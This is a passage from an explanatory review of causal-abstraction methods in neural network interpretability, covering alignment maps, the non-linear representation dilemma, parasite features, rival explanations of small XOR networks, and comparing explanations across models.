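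A hard intervention can't do this, because the new activations depend on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow *interventionals*, which turn a variable's existing mechanism into a new one. They show that certain families of interventionals behave like hard interventions on a new set of variables, here the sum and the difference. An algorithm can then be a constructive abstraction of the network rewritten in those variables. The framework also covers many existing techniques as special cases, including deleting parts of a network and steering its output by changing its activations.

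*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses training to find the new variables, a method it calls *distributed alignment search*. The method adjusts a rotation of a layer's activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Sutter and co-workers later called any reversible function used in this way an *alignment map*. Training maximises agreement under swaps, which is also the evidence that the network implements the algorithm, so a success is weaker evidence when the search can try more kinds of map.

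### Counting rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers listed 56 formulas for this function, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested only two of the formulas by hand and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each formula.

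They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such parts, which had an average of 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. These counts exclude readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

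Some of this multiplicity may be harmless. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, a researcher can swap it in either place, and Méloux and co-workers count the two locations as separate explanations. The task is also an undemanding test, because exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has to get at most 16 pairs of base and source right. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. A richer task therefore reduces the number of explanations, but these results give no reason to expect that only one would remain.

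Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations, but someone who wants to know which calculation the network performs could not.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

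A general theorem shows how bad the problem can get. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the alignment map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, for swaps built from real inputs, if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
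2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. By the second assumption, the activations determine the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's sum x + y from them even if the network never does. The map can put this sum in one set of coordinates and a unique label for the input in the rest. After a swap, the coordinates might contain the sum 9 and the label for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations, including some that make the network output 12, which exist by the third assumption.

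The second assumption almost always holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third assumption can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that even models with large vocabularies can produce every output in practice.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the comparisons within each pair were hard to find in the third layer, which suggested that the network made them in earlier layers. They appeared almost perfectly in every layer when the maps were non-linear. Even an untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%.

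The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size tested reached an IIA of 100%. These models can't complete the sentences correctly, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

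Alignment failed, however, for an algorithm that simply copied the first of the four objects. The IIA stayed near 50% whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They attribute this to a map that was too small, since the activations did seem to contain the object. They call the choice of which maps to allow a dilemma: a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but allowing every map makes it possible to find anything.

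### Restricting the maps

The usual reply is to accept the restriction to linear maps. The Pythia experiment gives this some support. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only late in training, and they followed the model's actual performance much more closely than non-linear maps did. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

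Whether networks store concepts linearly is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in a clearly non-linear form. It also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The paper connects the choice of map to the broader question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. So "setting the sum", unlike setting one activation, has no clear meaning until somebody has chosen which maps are permitted.

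Restriction doesn't guarantee uniqueness either. The 159 alignments for exclusive or used groups of neurons, with no learned rotation or other change of coordinates.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a network appear to have a causal link that it doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. An alignment map can still make it appear that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

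Some invented numbers show how. Let g be the activation of the extra neuron, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the activation that controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −0.5 for each. The map's coordinates are g + n and g − n, and the researcher swaps only the first:

| Base | Source | g + n after the swap | g − n after the swap | New n | Verb |
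|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Plural |
| woman | man | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Singular |

Both results fit the false rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. The map takes a direction that separates the inputs and uses it to push the activations along an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and co-workers call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can link two such directions whenever they exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated clusters. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

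Checking the network's output without any intervention is enough to reject this particular rule, because the output for "woman" is a singular verb. The second case is more troubling because the network does solve the task. Llama-3.1-8b, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm would record whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, then replacing the base's carry with the source's should change 91 to 81.

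Rotations alone could not align this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Sutter, Yao and co-workers examined the two coordinates that the map had identified and found that the direction separating inputs with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In a comparison case where the network does match verbs to singular and plural subjects, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produces their own output.

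Deleting the two coordinates lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random ones. This is strong evidence that the network barely uses them for addition, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The finding extends an earlier dispute. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction is not wrong in itself. That defence is weaker here because gender and grammatical number are unrelated in this task, regardless of the geometry of the activations.

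### Testing on new inputs

An alignment map that has memorised its training examples should fail on others. The theorem about non-linear maps guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map trained on some inputs will work on the rest. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. The perfect score on the untrained Pythia models is therefore much less impressive than it first appears.

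The requirement's usefulness depends on how new the inputs are. The same maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. The parasite features also did well on unseen examples, because their success comes from how the activations are arranged, not from memorisation. Testing on new inputs therefore protects well against overfitting but poorly against spurious links.

### Swaps that should and should not change the variable

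A single average can hide opposite kinds of failure. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports accuracy separately for two kinds of input pairs. *Sensitivity* is the accuracy on pairs where the swap should change the variable, and *invariance* is the accuracy on pairs where the variable has the same value in both inputs.

Suppose that 90% of the test pairs leave the variable unchanged and a researcher has aligned it with neurons that do nothing. If the output should change whenever the variable does, the overall IIA is 0.9, invariance is 1 and sensitivity is 0. If the researcher instead copies an entire layer, the output may change even when the variable is the same, which lowers invariance. In the task with four objects, Chang and co-workers' alignments averaged at least 0.99 on both measures for both comparisons.

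Neither score reveals a parasite feature. Under the conditions of the linear theorem, swaps between the two groups of inputs change the output as intended, and swaps within a group don't change it.

A high IIA also doesn't determine where a network represents a variable. Chang and colleagues looked for the letter of the correct answer in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, as it answered multiple-choice questions. A search through every layer gave an average IIA of 0.870, and a faster search gave 0.869. In the run for which they list locations, the first search chose 512 dimensions of layer 20 and the second chose 128 dimensions of layer 24. The scores may be close because the letter is available in both layers, but they don't show whether that is the reason. The researchers say that a high IIA supports an alignment on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact or constructive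 abstraction.

### Combining partial algorithms

An algorithm with an IIA of 0.7 might be exactly right for about 84% of inputs and fail on every swap that involves any other input, since 0.84² ≈ 0.7. Or it might fail on three in ten swaps for every input. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether such an algorithm is mostly correct or completely misleading, and propose dividing the inputs among several algorithms. For instance, a combined model of adding x, y and z could start with x + y when x is small and with y + z when x is larger. They assign inputs that no informative algorithm explains to the trivial algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer.

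They then measure *faithfulness*, which is the IIA, and *strength*, which is the share of inputs assigned to an informative algorithm. The trivial algorithm alone has perfect faithfulness and no strength. In a task with 64 logical expressions, individual algorithms explained at most about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, whereas one combination explained 75% and another 88%.

This description is more accurate than a single average, but it also gives the researcher more freedom, because the procedure chooses the groups based on which swaps succeed and counts only swaps within a group. Unless the groups follow a rule that researchers can state and test on other inputs, the combination may only record where each algorithm happened to work. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes a related approach by looking for sets of inputs on which every swap succeeds, so that researchers can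 see what an explanation misses and revise it.

### Comparing explanations without naming them

If a network has many explanations, one could study which networks share the same ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to write the explanation down:

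1. Make variants of each of the two networks by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task.
2. For each network in turn, check whether its activations resemble those of its own variant at least as closely as those of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times, and count the average number of "yes" answers per round, from 0 to 2.

The score, *congruity*, is 1 − |average − 1|. If the networks share an explanation, a network's own variant should win half the time, so the average and the score are both 1. If the network's own variant always wins, the average is 2 and the score is 0.

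Sun and Toneva first used networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks for each method. Networks with the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92 with each other, and the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits.

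Such comparisons could save work, because an explanation of a small network might carry over to a large one. But they don't show which of the algorithms that fit a single network to prefer. They also require knowing which components are irrelevant, and it is doubtful that we can know this when 85 different parts of a tiny network can each do its task alone. Because the measure of resemblance is linear, two networks that encode the same variable in different non-linear forms could appear to have nothing in common.
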